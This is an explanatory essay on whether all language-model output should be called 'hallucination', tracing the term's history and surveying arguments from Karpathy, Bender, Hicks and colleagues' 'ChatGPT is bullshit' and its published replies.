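# Whether everything a language model writes is a hallucination

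## How a language model answers, and what "hallucination" has meant

A large language model is a neural network that engineers train on a large body of text to predict what comes next, and then usually train further to act as an assistant. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. Their answers are fluent and often right, but some contain inventions, such as a book that doesn't exist or a wrong birthday. People usually call these inventions "hallucinations", but they disagree about whether the word describes a fault in some answers or a feature of all of them. The disagreement depends partly on how a model produces an answer.

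### From question to answer

Suppose a user types "What is the capital of Australia?" into a chatbot that cannot look anything up. Software cuts the text into tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model reads or produces in one step, and replaces each with a number. From these numbers, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which often has a hundred thousand entries or more. A selection rule then picks the token with the highest probability or draws one at random, so that a token with probability 0.2 comes up about one time in five. The software adds the chosen token to the end of the text and feeds the longer text back in. This repeats until the rule picks a special token that marks the end of the answer.

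Say the text so far reads "The capital of Australia is". Some invented numbers for the next token: Canberra 0.70, Sydney 0.22, Melbourne 0.05, and 0.03 spread over everything else. Suppose also that a full stop has probability 0.9 after either Canberra or Sydney. Multiplying along the way gives the probability of the finished sentence, which is 0.70 × 0.9 = 0.63 for the true one ending in Canberra and 0.22 × 0.9 = 0.198 for the false one ending in Sydney. For a text of any length the rule is

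p(w₁ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁),

where the bar means "given". Both sentences come out of the same loop by the same arithmetic, and no step in the loop compares either of them with an atlas. Whether the computations inside the network, the ones that yield the 0.70 and the 0.22, also look alike in the two cases is a separate matter, and the loop alone cannot settle it.

The random draw explains only some hallucinations. A network that put 0.5 on Sydney and 0.4 on Canberra would return the false sentence every time under the rule that always takes the top token. In *Just noise in the neurons*, the data scientist Chris von Csefalvay (2025) describes hallucinations as a drawback that comes with a model's "stochasticity", its reliance on chance. If he means the random draw, his explanation is incomplete.

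The probabilities come from training, during which a program shows the network a passage, compares the computed probabilities with the token that really came next, and slightly changes the network's parameters (its adjustable numbers) to make that token more probable. Canberra gets the highest probability because text about Australia's capital mostly names Canberra. When hardly any text mentions a fact, the network may not give any one answer a much higher probability than the others. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all in the requested format, but his birthday is in autumn.

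The same researchers warn against reading too much into the word-by-word procedure. Any probability distribution over whole texts can be written as a series of next-word choices, so they argue that, statistically, the procedure matters no more than the fact that people also speak one word at a time. They attribute the errors to fitting a model to the distribution of language, which would cause errors however the text was produced. That seems right as far as it goes, so "it only predicts the next word" is a weaker argument than it sounds.

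### Three kinds of system

After this first round of training, the network is a base model. It continues text, so given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, as in a quiz. It is trained to match the distribution of its training text, which is different from avoiding errors. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that always printed "I don't know" would make no errors but would be useless as a model of language.

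In an earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved a theorem about this stage in particular. It shows that a well-calibrated base model (roughly, one whose computed probabilities match the actual frequencies) must produce falsehoods at a certain rate about arbitrary facts, meaning facts that nobody could work out from the training text. They concluded that such models may need later training to bring the rate down. The theorem covers base models and does not show that chatbots must hallucinate, though people sometimes cite it as if it did.

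Later training, called post-training, turns the base model into an assistant. Developers supply examples of good answers, have people or other models rate the outputs, and adjust the parameters to make highly rated outputs more likely. The loop stays the same, but the probabilities change. For example, "I don't know" can become the likely continuation where a base model would have supplied a date. Declining in this way is called abstention. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that post-training reduces hallucination, including the repetition of conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. But the birthday answers came from a post-trained assistant that had been invited to abstain, so as of May 2025 post-training had not stopped models from guessing in every case.

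Developers can also connect the assistant to search and other tools. Software outside the network runs a web search, a calculator or a piece of code, and pastes the result into the text before the network computes the next token. With a page about Canberra in the input, the invented 0.70 might become 0.99. In another test, Kalai and colleagues asked three assistants for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. All three gave wrong titles, and they placed the dissertation at Carnegie Mellon in 2002, Harvard in 2005 and MIT in 2007. The correct year is 2001. None of the three had searched the web. They answered closed-book, from stored parameters alone, although a library catalogue would have supplied the title.

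Anyone who makes a general statement about "language models" therefore has to say which systems it covers. The claim that nothing checks the words against the world is plainly true of a base model completing a sentence, but it needs much more argument when applied to a system that has just run a program it wrote and read the error message.

### The word before chatbots

In computing, "hallucination" first meant something engineers wanted. In the 1980s Eric Mjolsness, a doctoral student at Caltech, was trying to build a neural network to clean up noisy fingerprint images. In *Neural Networks, Pattern Recognition, and Fingerprint Hallucination*, Mjolsness (1986) proposed first getting a network to produce clean, fingerprint-like ridges from random input, then modifying it so that a real print produced a clean pattern close to the original. He called the first step "hallucination". It gave the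 network the right "vocabulary" of outputs before the second step matched those outputs to real prints.

Most histories start later, with a program for enlarging pictures of faces. In a footnote to *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) trace the word's first appearance to *Hallucinating Faces* (Baker and Kanade, 2000), though the fingerprint thesis is fourteen years older. Baker and Kanade worked on surveillance images in which a face might measure 12 by 16 pixels. For each point in the small image, their program searched the same region of a set of training faces for the closest match and used its fine detail. The resulting pictures had 16 to 64 times as many pixels. "The additional pixels are, in effect, hallucinated," they wrote.

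They then measured how far the hallucinated pixels lay from the real high-resolution photograph. With around 5,000 training samples, the method almost never did worse than a standard interpolation method, which fills in new pixels by smoothing between the old ones. It worked only on faces, and did worse on a mixed set of pictures, mostly outdoor scenes. A hallucinated pixel could therefore be accurate. The word meant that the detail came from other people's faces instead of the picture at hand. People who now apply the word to everything a language model writes use it in much the same way.

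By 2018 the word had become a criticism. *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues, 2018) used it for translations "completely untethered from the source material". *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt, 2021) described two common forms: detached output, which has nothing to do with the source sentence, and oscillatory output, which keeps repeating a phrase. The researchers could produce both by adding particular kinds of noise to the training text.

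Researchers on summarisation defined the word more strictly, counting any text the source did not support as hallucination, whether it was right or wrong. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had annotators compare 500 BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, some by machines and some by the journalists themselves, and mark every stretch of a summary that the article did not support. One article about a London mayoral election never gave the year, but the journalist's summary and a model's both added "2016". Both additions were true, but still counted as hallucinations. Maynez and colleagues found hallucinations in more than 70 per cent of single-sentence summaries. That figure describes the systems of 2020 and indicates little about current ones, though the definition has lasted better. They also remarked in passing that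 open-ended writing, where no source exists, "requires the model to hallucinate text".

Chatbots then brought the word into general use and changed what the output is checked against. A person who asks a chatbot for game tips or a birthday supplies no document, so the answer can only be compared with the world, or perhaps with the training text. Kalai and colleagues use hallucination to mean "plausible falsehoods", and they note a rival definition, output "not grounded in the training data". Usage had never been uniform. *AI Hallucinations* (2024) collects definitions from the research literature, and those from 2017 to 2020 alone include text that is unfaithful to its source, text that adds to its input, and text that is incorrect and unsupported. In this report, hallucination in the narrow sense means plausible output that is false or unsupported by the source it should follow.

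Some writers would drop the word "hallucination". In psychology it means a perception without a stimulus, and von Csefalvay objects that a language model perceives nothing and so cannot misperceive; "wrong" would be enough. His objection to the metaphor is reasonable, but changing the word would not settle whether a model's right and wrong answers are the same sort of thing.

### Factual, faithful, intrinsic, extrinsic

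An output is factual if it agrees with how the world is, and faithful if it agrees with a given source, whether or not the source is true. An output can be one without the other. When someone asked Google what to do about cheese sliding off a pizza, its AI Overviews feature, which summarises search results, suggested adding glue. The advice was false, and it came from a joke on the forum site Reddit. News coverage called this a hallucination, but Freethought Blogs' *Two kinds of LLM hallucinations* questions whether the technical term applies, since the summary was faithful to what it summarised. An output can also be true but unfaithful, like the "2016" in the election summary.

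Unfaithful output can also be classified by how it relates to the source. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source. In an example from Ji and colleagues, a summary gives 2021 as the year American regulators approved the first Ebola vaccine, when the source gives 2019. An extrinsic hallucination adds something that the source neither supports nor contradicts. In their example, an article mentions clinical trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, and the summary adds that China has started such trials, which could well have been correct. Ji and colleagues even count it as a hallucination when a model repeats a real person's phone number from its training text, because the number does not appear in the source it was given.

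These terms have since changed meaning. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) defines extrinsic hallucination as output inconsistent with the training data or with reality. By that definition, the sentence about China, if true, would not normally be a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues define intrinsic hallucination as output that contradicts the user's prompt, and they illustrate it by asking how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". The correct answer is 1, but DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris, 2025) defines faithfulness to include agreement with the "ground truth or source material", which merges it with factuality. A published hallucination rate therefore means little unless the reader knows what the graders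 compared the output with.

The term "grounding" causes similar confusion. It means a connection that makes an output depend on what the output is about, but writers use it for three kinds of connection. A word such as "Canberra" is grounded if something ties its use to the actual city. A statement is grounded in a document if the document supports it. An answer is grounded in a check if a test of the result, such as running the code or redoing the sum, determines whether the answer is accepted.

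The universal claim is that everything a language model writes, true or false, is hallucination. A well-known version comes from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy.

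## The case that every output is a hallucination

### Who makes the claim, and what for

Karpathy, then at OpenAI, wrote on 9 December 2023 that "in some sense, hallucination is all LLMs [large language models] do" (quoted in Willison 2023). He called the models "dream machines". In his description, a prompt starts the dream and the model continues it from a "hazy recollection" of its training documents, usually with a useful result. People call a false result a hallucination, but on his account the model produces it the same way as any other.

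Karpathy meant this as praise. He pointed out that a search engine returns stored documents word for word, so it never produces anything new. He put the search engine at 0 per cent dreaming and the language model at 100 per cent. According to The Decoder's *Here is an interesting take on LLM hallucinations by Andrej Karpathy*, he was building a personal assistant at OpenAI at the time, and he argued that such assistants have a hallucination problem engineers should fix, but the bare models inside them do not.

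In his full post, copied in the forum thread *Fake news*, Karpathy admits to being "super pedantic" and lists remedies. Engineers can put retrieved documents into the input, give the model tools, or have it review and verify its own answers. They can also generate several answers and look for disagreements, or estimate the model's uncertainty from the activity inside the network. Those last two methods work only if right and wrong answers tend to differ in some measurable way, so Karpathy can't have meant that they are alike in every respect.

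Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, had gone further four months earlier. Language models "are designed to make things up. That's all they do," she said in a report by O'Brien (2023), *Tech experts are starting to doubt that ChatGPT and A.I. 'hallucinations' will...*. When the text turns out to be correct, she added, "that is by chance", a claim Karpathy's post does not make. Bender accepted that developers could tune models to be right more often, but expected the remaining errors to be about obscure matters, where readers would be less likely to notice them. In the same report, Shane Orlick, the president of the AI writing company Jasper, called hallucinations "an added bonus" because customers got ideas from them.

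Some software engineers have turned the claim into practical advice. Fowler (2025), in *Some thoughts on LLMs and Software Development*, credits his former colleague Rebecca Parsons with the view that hallucinations are *the* feature of language models. On this view, everything a model produces is a hallucination, and people find some of them useful. Fowler concludes that users should ask a model the same question more than once, perhaps in different words, and compare the answers. If they want a number, they should ask at least three times. They shouldn't ask for a calculation that ordinary software can do, but they can ask for code that does it, again more than once. He compares these precautions to the tolerance that a structural engineer builds in for factors she can't measure.

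Asking a model the same question again exposes an answer that keeps changing, like the three birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai. It is less likely to expose a stable error, such as the miscounted Ds in "DEEPSEEK" that Kalai and colleagues recorded, because someone who asked three times could easily have seen the same wrong number each time.

Jürgen Geuter and Andrew Glassner are more concerned with how companies talk about their products. In *It's all hallucinations*, Geuter, who blogs as "tante", objects to the familiar story in which early versions of a technology are faulty and later ones get better. He thinks that treating hallucinations as one of these early faults suggests a difference between true and false output that doesn't exist. "Everything an LLM generates is a hallucination, some just might accidentally be true," he writes. He says he doesn't mean that all of it is incorrect.

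In *Chatbots Hallucinate Everything, Always*, Glassner argues that the word "hallucination" suggests that a chatbot's output is normally "reality-based", with occasional lapses. He thinks this plays down the problem and helps protect the profits of the companies selling chatbots. He compares it to someone who eats only pancakes saying "Sometimes I eat pancakes", which is true but leads listeners to assume that the person eats other things too. He doesn't object to specialists using the word in a narrow technical sense.

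Geuter and Glassner are more convincing about the word "hallucination" than about companies' promises to reduce false answers. Even if the same process produces both true and false answers, further training could still make the false ones rarer.

In KMWorld's *On Chat AI and BS*, David Weinberger applies the word "hallucination" to every statement a chatbot produces. He compares a language model to a person in the desert who hallucinates oases constantly, "except sometimes there happen to be oases there". He rejects "lie" because a chatbot has no intentions. He thinks "mistake" doesn't fit well either, since someone who answers a true-false test by flipping a coin hasn't made a mistake in the usual sense when the coin comes up wrong. He also prefers "hallucination" to "BS", because a person who panics at an imaginary deer in the road really believes in the deer.

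Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, has made similar but weaker claims. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Will Never Stop Hallucinating*, he says there is no way to guarantee that what a model generates is factual, and that all computer-generated "creativity is hallucination, to some extent". An answer can be well founded without a guarantee, and "to some extent" allows for degrees. The article also reports his view that models hallucinate even on simple requests, which would be an odd thing to add if he thought they hallucinated on every request. He recommends combining models with verifiers, meaning people or programs that check the output.

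### The argument in steps

Most of these writers make their case in a few paragraphs, and none of them sets it out formally. Their reasons can be put together as follows:

1. The same process produces a model's true outputs and its false ones.
2. No step in that process compares the output with the world.
3. Training rewards likely text rather than true text.
4. So when an output is true, it is true by accident.

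Nearly everyone who makes the universal claim relies on the argument that a single process produces both true and false outputs. This is the main point for Karpathy, Glassner and Weinberger. Weinberger says that a model fabricates its true answers "in precisely the same way" as its false ones. An example in Bown's *"Hallucinating" AIs Sound Creative, but Let's Not Celebrate Being Wrong* shows the argument's appeal. Bown asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model, to complete the title of a 2004 paper by Keith Downing that begins "Development and the". It answered "Development and the Baldwin Effect: Evolution by Any Other Name?" Bown objects only to the part after the colon, which is the title of a different paper. The model produced this invented part by the same procedure as the rest, and nothing in the answer marked where it began.

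Bown himself puts more weight on the models' failure to check anything against an external perception. Not hallucinating would require that check, so he suggests it might be better to say that everything GPT does is a hallucination. Glassner makes the same point about single words, saying that no mechanism determines whether a chosen word refers to anything that exists. Geuter says people can tell a real touch from an imagined one by whether something touched them, but a model has no sensor data, only the text it was trained on.

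This premise fits closed-book answering better than it fits tool use. Bown noticed this himself when he watched a version of GPT write code, run it on a server and adapt its next step to the result. He also thought web search might reduce the number of people who unknowingly receive false information. A defender of the premise could reply that tools improve the network's input without changing how it produces text. The network still treats whatever a tool returns as more text to continue. It also composes search queries the same way, so it may produce the wrong query or misinterpret the results.

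Bender's remark about chance depends mainly on what training rewards. She describes a language model as estimating how likely one sequence of words is compared with another, and likelihood is different from truth. Kalai and colleagues show that even if the training text contained no errors, the statistical objective of the first round of training would still lead to a model that makes some, so false statements in the text can't be the whole explanation for a model's errors. But Bender's description fits that first round better than it fits post-training. If the people who rate an assistant's answers prefer the accurate ones, post-training rewards accuracy too, at least where the raters can recognise it.

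The weakest step in the argument is from these premises to the conclusion that true outputs are true by accident. Likely text and true text overlap, and Weinberger says it is "no accident" that most chatbot output is true. He argues that most of what people have written contains truth about the world, and that this affects which words occur near which others. Even *Don Quixote* has its fictional knight travel through Spain and meet windmills, both of which are real. Weinberger therefore accepts that every output is a hallucination but not that the true ones are accidents, while Geuter and Bender accept both claims.

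Defenders of "accident" can answer that a method may be right very often and still have no connection to the case at hand. Suppose someone in Cairo writes a weather report every morning without looking outside, using whatever such reports usually contain. "Sunny" will be correct on most days, but the writer would have used it on a rainy morning too, so even when the report is correct, that day's weather had no influence on it. Weinberger's side can reply that reports from Cairo usually contain the word "sunny" because Cairo is usually sunny, so the writer does depend on the weather, but only indirectly and on average. One of the main disputes is whether that kind of dependence is enough to rule out luck.

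Even if true outputs are accidental, it doesn't follow that they are hallucinations. The argument also needs the premise that whether something is a hallucination depends on how it came about, not on whether it is false. Weinberger's desert traveller makes this plausible. A man who would have seen an oasis wherever he looked is still hallucinating when he happens to look at a real one. The old research on summaries also offers some support, since it counted the correct "2016" as a hallucination. But its annotators checked statements against a particular document and found that many were not hallucinations, whereas the universal claim counts every statement as one.

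The writers also interpret this premise differently. Geuter starts from the psychological definition of a hallucination, a perception without a stimulus. He has to stretch it to cover models, and he admits that the term treats statistical systems as if they were people. Bown's point is that nothing checks the output. Karpathy seems to mean only that a model generates text from a blurred memory, whereas a search engine copies existing text. His version doesn't depend on the step about accident, and he could accept everything Weinberger says about why the output is mostly true. Karpathy therefore claims much less than Geuter does by calling everything a model writes a hallucination.

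### "ChatGPT is bullshit"

Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), three philosophers at the University of Glasgow, make the most developed academic argument of this kind. They start from similar premises but reject the word "hallucination". In *ChatGPT is bullshit*, published in June 2024, they argue that the right word is "bullshit", in the sense the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave it in his 1986 essay *On Bullshit*.

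According to Frankfurt, the liar and the bullshitter both pretend to be trying to tell the truth. The liar hides the fact that he wants people to believe something he thinks is false, while the bullshitter hides the fact that "the truth-values of his statements are of no central interest to him" (quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*). The bullshitter neither reports the truth nor conceals it, because he has some other aim. Typical examples are a student who hasn't done the reading but wants to sound knowledgeable, and a politician who says whatever will please voters.

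Hicks and colleagues separate two ideas in Frankfurt's account of bullshit, indifference to truth and deception about the speaker's agenda. They take indifference to truth as the general definition. Bullshit is "hard" if the speaker also intends to mislead the audience about that agenda, and "soft" otherwise. They think Frankfurt's own examples call for the soft kind. In one, Fania Pascal, who was ill, told her friend Wittgenstein that she felt like a dog that had just been run over. She had no idea how such a dog feels, but she was hardly trying to deceive him about that.

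"ChatGPT is bullshit" confidently claims that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit, and argues for this by considering two cases. If ChatGPT has no intentions, it doesn't intend to convey truths, and so it is indifferent to them. If it does have intentions, its design shows that it aims to be convincing rather than accurate, because it is built to find a likely continuation of a text.

The first half of this argument is not enough by itself. A rock also has no intention to convey truths, but it isn't a bullshitter. Hicks and colleagues raise this example and answer that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces text that looks like a series of claims, and that its function is to make the text convincing. Their argument therefore depends mostly on what the program is for, and so on the premise that training rewards likely text. If developers also train a model to be accurate, it is less obvious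 that convincing people is its only function.

Hicks and colleagues present hard bullshit as a more controversial possibility. They say ChatGPT's main function is to imitate human speech, which gives readers the impression of someone with beliefs and aims. Training shaped that function in a way that resembles artificial selection, and some philosophers think selection can give a thing goals much as intentions do. They also appeal to Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the practice of predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. They argue that people who take this stance will predict ChatGPT better by supposing that it wants to pass for a normal conversation partner than by supposing that it wants to tell the truth. They add that even if the program has no intentions, its users may. For example, a student who hands in a generated essay wants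 the teacher to think an attentive person wrote it.

Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* argues against the word "hallucination" by contrasting ChatGPT with Macbeth, who sees a dagger floating in front of him. Macbeth's eyesight normally tells him about the world, and on this occasion it has failed. ChatGPT, the article argues, has no such ability that could fail, because it never tries to represent the world. The article also rejects "confabulation", which in psychology means filling a gap in memory with false material, without intending to deceive. The word would suggest that the program makes something up only when its memory has a gap, whereas it predicts the next token in the same way throughout.

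Geuter and Glassner apply "hallucination" to everything a language model writes because one process produces all of it. Hicks and colleagues start from the same fact but conclude that the word should be dropped, because they think it always implies a departure from how the model normally works. This part of the disagreement is about vocabulary, since all of them describe how the text is produced in much the same way.

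Hicks and colleagues think the choice of word has practical effects. People who believe a chatbot misperceives things may try to fix it by connecting it to real sources, an approach that Hicks and colleagues thought had failed. They were judging the search and calculation tools of 2023, so that part of their case needs newer evidence. They also worry that "hallucination" encourages people to see the program as a person, and so to blame the software instead of its developers and users.

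Hicks and colleagues hold that ChatGPT is "bullshitting even when it says true things". This follows from Frankfurt's definition, under which a statement is bullshit if the speaker has no interest in whether it is true. The unprepared student may get several facts right, and a few facts will make the performance more convincing. If people are right more often than chance, true sentences will tend to be more likely continuations than false ones. Hicks and colleagues allow that ChatGPT may therefore do better than chance, but they hold that where it tracks truth, it does so "indirectly, and incidentally".

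A high rate of correct answers would count against Bender's remark that a model is right by chance, but not against their position, because it wouldn't show that the model, or anyone using it, cares about the truth. The drawback is that "bullshit" in this sense indicates very little about how often the output is wrong.

### A modest reading and a strong one

People who say that everything a model writes is hallucination may mean only that the same mechanism produces all the output, true and false, which is a claim about how the text comes about. They may instead be making a stronger claim about what people should believe, that no output deserves more trust than any other.

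The modest reading is correct at the level of the token-by-token loop. The strong reading doesn't follow from it, because one mechanism can be reliable in some conditions and unreliable in others. A kitchen scale uses the same spring for everything, yet it may weigh 500 grams of flour quite well and be useless for 2 grams of yeast. A cook who knows this will trust it for the flour and ignore it for the yeast. To establish the strong reading, someone would have to show that language models have no such pattern, and that the type of question, the state of the network, and the agreement between repeated answers give no sign of which outputs are more likely to be true.

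Geuter and Glassner come closest to the strong reading. Geuter writes that, for the model, a true line has "absolutely no different quality" from a false one, and Glassner says "there is no difference" between ordinary and hallucinated output. But Geuter also hopes his use of the word will help people see where these systems are appropriate, which makes sense only if some uses are safer than others. Fowler's advice to compare answers would be pointless on the strong reading, since agreement between them would mean nothing. Hicks and colleagues warn readers to be wary of relying on any of the outputs, but what they concede about accuracy implies that some deserve more wariness than others. A newcomer might well take the strong reading from a title like *Chatbots Hallucinate Everything, Always*, but it is hard to find anyone who holds it consistently.

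A more defensible warning is that readers often can't tell the true parts from the false ones by looking at the text. The invented half of the Downing title looks as credible as the other half, and Bender's point about obscure errors suggests that such cases may get harder to spot as models improve. That is a good reason to check answers that matter, but it doesn't justify the strong reading, which would treat an answer about the capital of Australia the same as one about Adam Kalai's birthday.

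## The objection that the word no longer separates anything

If everything a language model writes is a hallucination, the word can't distinguish bad outputs from good ones. This is the main conceptual objection to the universal claim. Suppose a lawyer asks a chatbot for five court cases that support her argument, and it gives her four real ones and one that never took place. In the narrow sense of the word, only the fifth is a hallucination. Under the universal claim all five are, so she needs another word for what is wrong with the fifth.

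The same problem comes up when models improve. Suppose one model gives false answers to 20 questions out of 100 and its successor to 5. The hallucination rate falls from 20 per cent to 5 in the narrow sense but stays at 100 per cent in the broad sense, so the broad rate does not reflect the improvement.

### The argument on the forums

When OpenAI presented Kalai and colleagues' paper in 2025, a commenter on a programmers' forum complained about people who respond that hallucinating is all models do. The commenter wrote that this response "collapses the distinction entirely" and ignores that some models hallucinate much less than others. Someone replied that this was a problem only for OpenAI, which has products to sell, but the lawyer has the same problem even though she isn't selling anything.

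Another comment in that discussion contains a better reply. Its writer conceded that people who build language models gain nothing from the broad use, but said that people who study AI more generally may want to compare language models with designs that work differently. Used this way, the word distinguishes between systems instead of between outputs. Karpathy contrasted language models with search engines. A commenter on Fowler's post made a similar contrast, pointing out that a coding agent runs the code it has generated through an ordinary compiler, which doesn't hallucinate.

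The broad use of "hallucination" still has content. "Mortal" applies to every human being, and it is still informative to say that all humans are mortal. The argument from lost contrast shows that the broad word can't be used to distinguish among one model's answers, but it doesn't show that the universal claim is false.

In the discussion of Fowler's post, one commenter objected that most of the supposed hallucinations are true. Another thought Fowler had missed that the term refers to a specific kind of bad behaviour. Someone replied that a model produces true and false statements by the same process, and asked what the specific behaviour was supposed to be.

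"Hallucination" can mean an output with a certain fault, whatever process produced it. Similarly, a typist hits right and wrong letters with the same fingers on the same keys, and "typo" is still a useful word for the wrong ones.

A commenter on the OpenAI paper demanded an objective test for hallucinations that didn't involve looking at an output and seeing that it was wrong. Another replied that judging an answer requires knowing the truth, so using that knowledge is fair. That seems right, since whether a court case exists doesn't depend on what the model could have known. But the readers who most need a warning don't already know the truth, so they can't apply the label.

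One participant in the Fowler discussion thought both sides were correct but defined "hallucination" differently. The objector judged an output by whether it was true, and Fowler judged it by how the model produced it.

### By how it arose, or by what is wrong with it

Philosophers who write about bullshit call these two approaches process-based and output-based definitions. A process-based definition classifies an output by how it arose, and an output-based definition classifies it by its faults. Three cases show how each definition affects the meaning of "hallucination".

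In the first, a model answers without looking anything up that the capital of Australia is Canberra, which it can do because much of its training text contained that fact. This answer is a hallucination if the word means any text that a model produces without checking it against the world, but not if it means a plausible falsehood. The second definition is closer to how people normally use the word.

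Suppose a model has no information about Adam Kalai's birthday and makes up a date, as DeepSeek-V3 did, but happens to be right. The guess is not a hallucination under the output-based definition, because the date is true. It is a hallucination under the process-based definition, but so is the answer Canberra. Neither definition separates the recalled answer from the lucky guess. A user has good reason to want them separated, because if she asks again, she will probably still get Canberra but a different birthday.

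The third case is a faithful summary of a false source, such as Google's glue-on-pizza advice. Under the output-based approach, it is a hallucination by the standard of factuality but not by the standard of faithfulness. Under the broad process-based definition, it is again a hallucination, because the usual loop produced it. That label wouldn't help an engineer fix the feature, because she needs to know that the summary matched its source and the error was in the search results.

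The lucky guess is a good reason to care about process, but the universal claim describes the process too coarsely to distinguish such a guess from an informed answer. "No step compares the words with the world" is true of both closed-book answers. They differ in whether the answer depended on information about the particular fact. Text about Australia made Canberra likely, whereas nothing about Kalai made the model choose his real birthday over other dates. A definition based on that difference would still be about process, and many outputs would not count as hallucinations under it. Whether the difference shows up in the network's computations is an empirical question.

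### Replies to "ChatGPT is bullshit"

Hicks and colleagues argue that ChatGPT is bullshitting even when its output is true. Their argument is also based on how the output is produced, so the published replies to it are relevant to the word "hallucination" too.

Fisher (2024) thinks the comparison with bullshitters is broadly right but that Frankfurt's account needs revising before it applies to a machine. Hicks and colleagues treat indifference to truth as simply having no attitude towards it. Fisher objects that something with no attitudes or intentions doesn't say anything, just as stones on a beach that happen to form the word "hi" don't greet anyone.

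She therefore defines "mindless bullshitting" by a procedure instead of an attitude. A model does it when it answers a factual question without first assessing whether the answer is true. Ordinary text generation counts because, she says, it includes no such assessment as far as anyone knows.

Fisher concludes that, under this definition, models can bullshit but need not. Developers could have a system compare a draft with online sources before the user sees it, then remove or flag whatever doesn't match. The system could also recognise a factual question and send it to other software. In 2023, a ChatGPT plug-in could send a question about the distance between two cities to the calculation service Wolfram|Alpha. Or the system could retrieve a statement from an outside source and pass it on. Fisher doesn't require the result to be true or the sources to be good, since a person who repeats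 a false belief picked up from poor evidence isn't bullshitting either.

Her main example shows how hard the definition is to apply from outside. In October 2023 she asked ChatGPT to describe the time John Major, the former British prime minister, fell into a pond. She knew of no such event, but ChatGPT described one, set in the summer of 1992, with photographers at the scene. In November it answered the same prompt by saying that no such incident was on record.

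ChatGPT seemed to Fisher to have begun checking its answers, though she adds that other users were still getting false stories. But the second answer may not have involved a check. Post-training can make "there is no record of that" the likely continuation, and the user sees the same words either way. Taken literally, the definition implies that a model that has only learned to respond like this is still bullshitting, unless something inside the network amounts to an assessment. That seems harsh, since the answer was cautious and, as far as Fisher knew, correct.

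The glue case raises a different problem for her. She thinks a system that retrieves a statement and repeats it has avoided bullshitting, but she also says that some account must be taken of truth or falsity. Software that finds a joke and passes it on as advice has consulted a source but hasn't done the checking that her definition requires.

In a 2025 reply to Hicks and colleagues, David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan propose defining bullshit by the output instead of by indifference to truth. According to the philosopher Jeremy Wyatt's talk *Output first*, which builds on their case, they point out that models fine-tuned for correctness appear to track truth, so calling them wholly indifferent to it is misleading. Such models still sometimes produce text that is false, illogical or shallow, and an output-based account can call that text bullshit without any claim about indifference. Gunkel and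 Coghlan also dislike the comparison with a human bullshitter, who could have cared about the truth and didn't, since it is much more doubtful that a language model could ever care.

Their other complaint is again the argument from lost contrast, which Wyatt illustrates with two requests. He asks ChatGPT for five recent articles on a theory of truth, and it lists five that don't exist. He then asks Claude, Anthropic's assistant, for a tough referee's report on a draft of his own, and the report identifies real flaws he had missed. It would be natural to call the list bullshit, but Hicks and colleagues also have to call the report bullshit, which would be odd.

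By Wyatt's own definition, a statement offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if it furthers none of the inquiry's aims. He is simplifying Florian Cova's (2024) account, in which bullshit is something that looks valuable at first but turns out on inspection not to be. In Cova's example, a tourist in Nice orders a dish with a magnificent name and gets sardines in oil. The name was accurate in its way, and a trained diner might have guessed what it meant, so bullshit needn't be false.

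This handles the list and the report well, but the lucky birthday less well. If the aim of the inquiry is just to get the right date, the guess furthers it and isn't bullshit, but the guess contributes very little if the aim is also to have some reason to believe the date. Wyatt lists poor grounding in the available evidence as one of the features that make a statement more likely to be bullshit, which suggests he would be suspicious of the guess. But grounding depends partly on where an answer came from, so considering it brings back the process he wanted to set aside.

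He does consider process when he defines the activity of bullshitting, proposing that something is bullshitting when it carries out a process that produces bullshit more often than not. He also thinks a model's disposition to produce bullshit varies with the context. Suppose a model has seen only medical articles published since 2000 and was trained to answer every question. It would be disposed to produce bullshit if asked when Sally Hemings, whom Thomas Jefferson enslaved, was born. A model that could draw on a large body of early American history, and was trained to answer only when it had the information, would not be. This difference between the two models is more useful to know than the fact that both predict tokens.

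Hicks and colleagues' original paper already partly answers the complaint about contrast. They were describing an activity, so a good referee's report counts against them no more than any other accurate output. They concede that ChatGPT may track truth "incidentally", which weakens the point about fine-tuning but doesn't remove it, because "incidentally" is a strange word for the result when developers adjust a model specifically to make it more accurate. Wyatt accepts that the objections aren't decisive and that a more sophisticated process-based account might escape some of them. Fisher's account is already selective in the way Wyatt wants, since it counts only unchecked answers.

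Tigard's *On bullshit, large language models, and the need to curb your enthusiasm* (2025) offers a short guide to calling bullshit on ChatGPT and similar systems, including when it might not be a good idea. He says critics need to understand how the models work and what they produce, and be able to recognise bullshit. On this account, critics should make the charge only on particular occasions, and they can be wrong.

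Later in 2025, Andrew Routledge published a further rebuttal, *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, in *Ethics and Information Technology*, the journal that had published the original paper. Routledge (2025) argues that Fisher, Tigard, and Gunkel and Coghlan had either answered only part of the case or failed to answer it on its own terms. This complaint is fair against anyone who simply substitutes a new definition of bullshit, because Hicks and colleagues can keep the old one.

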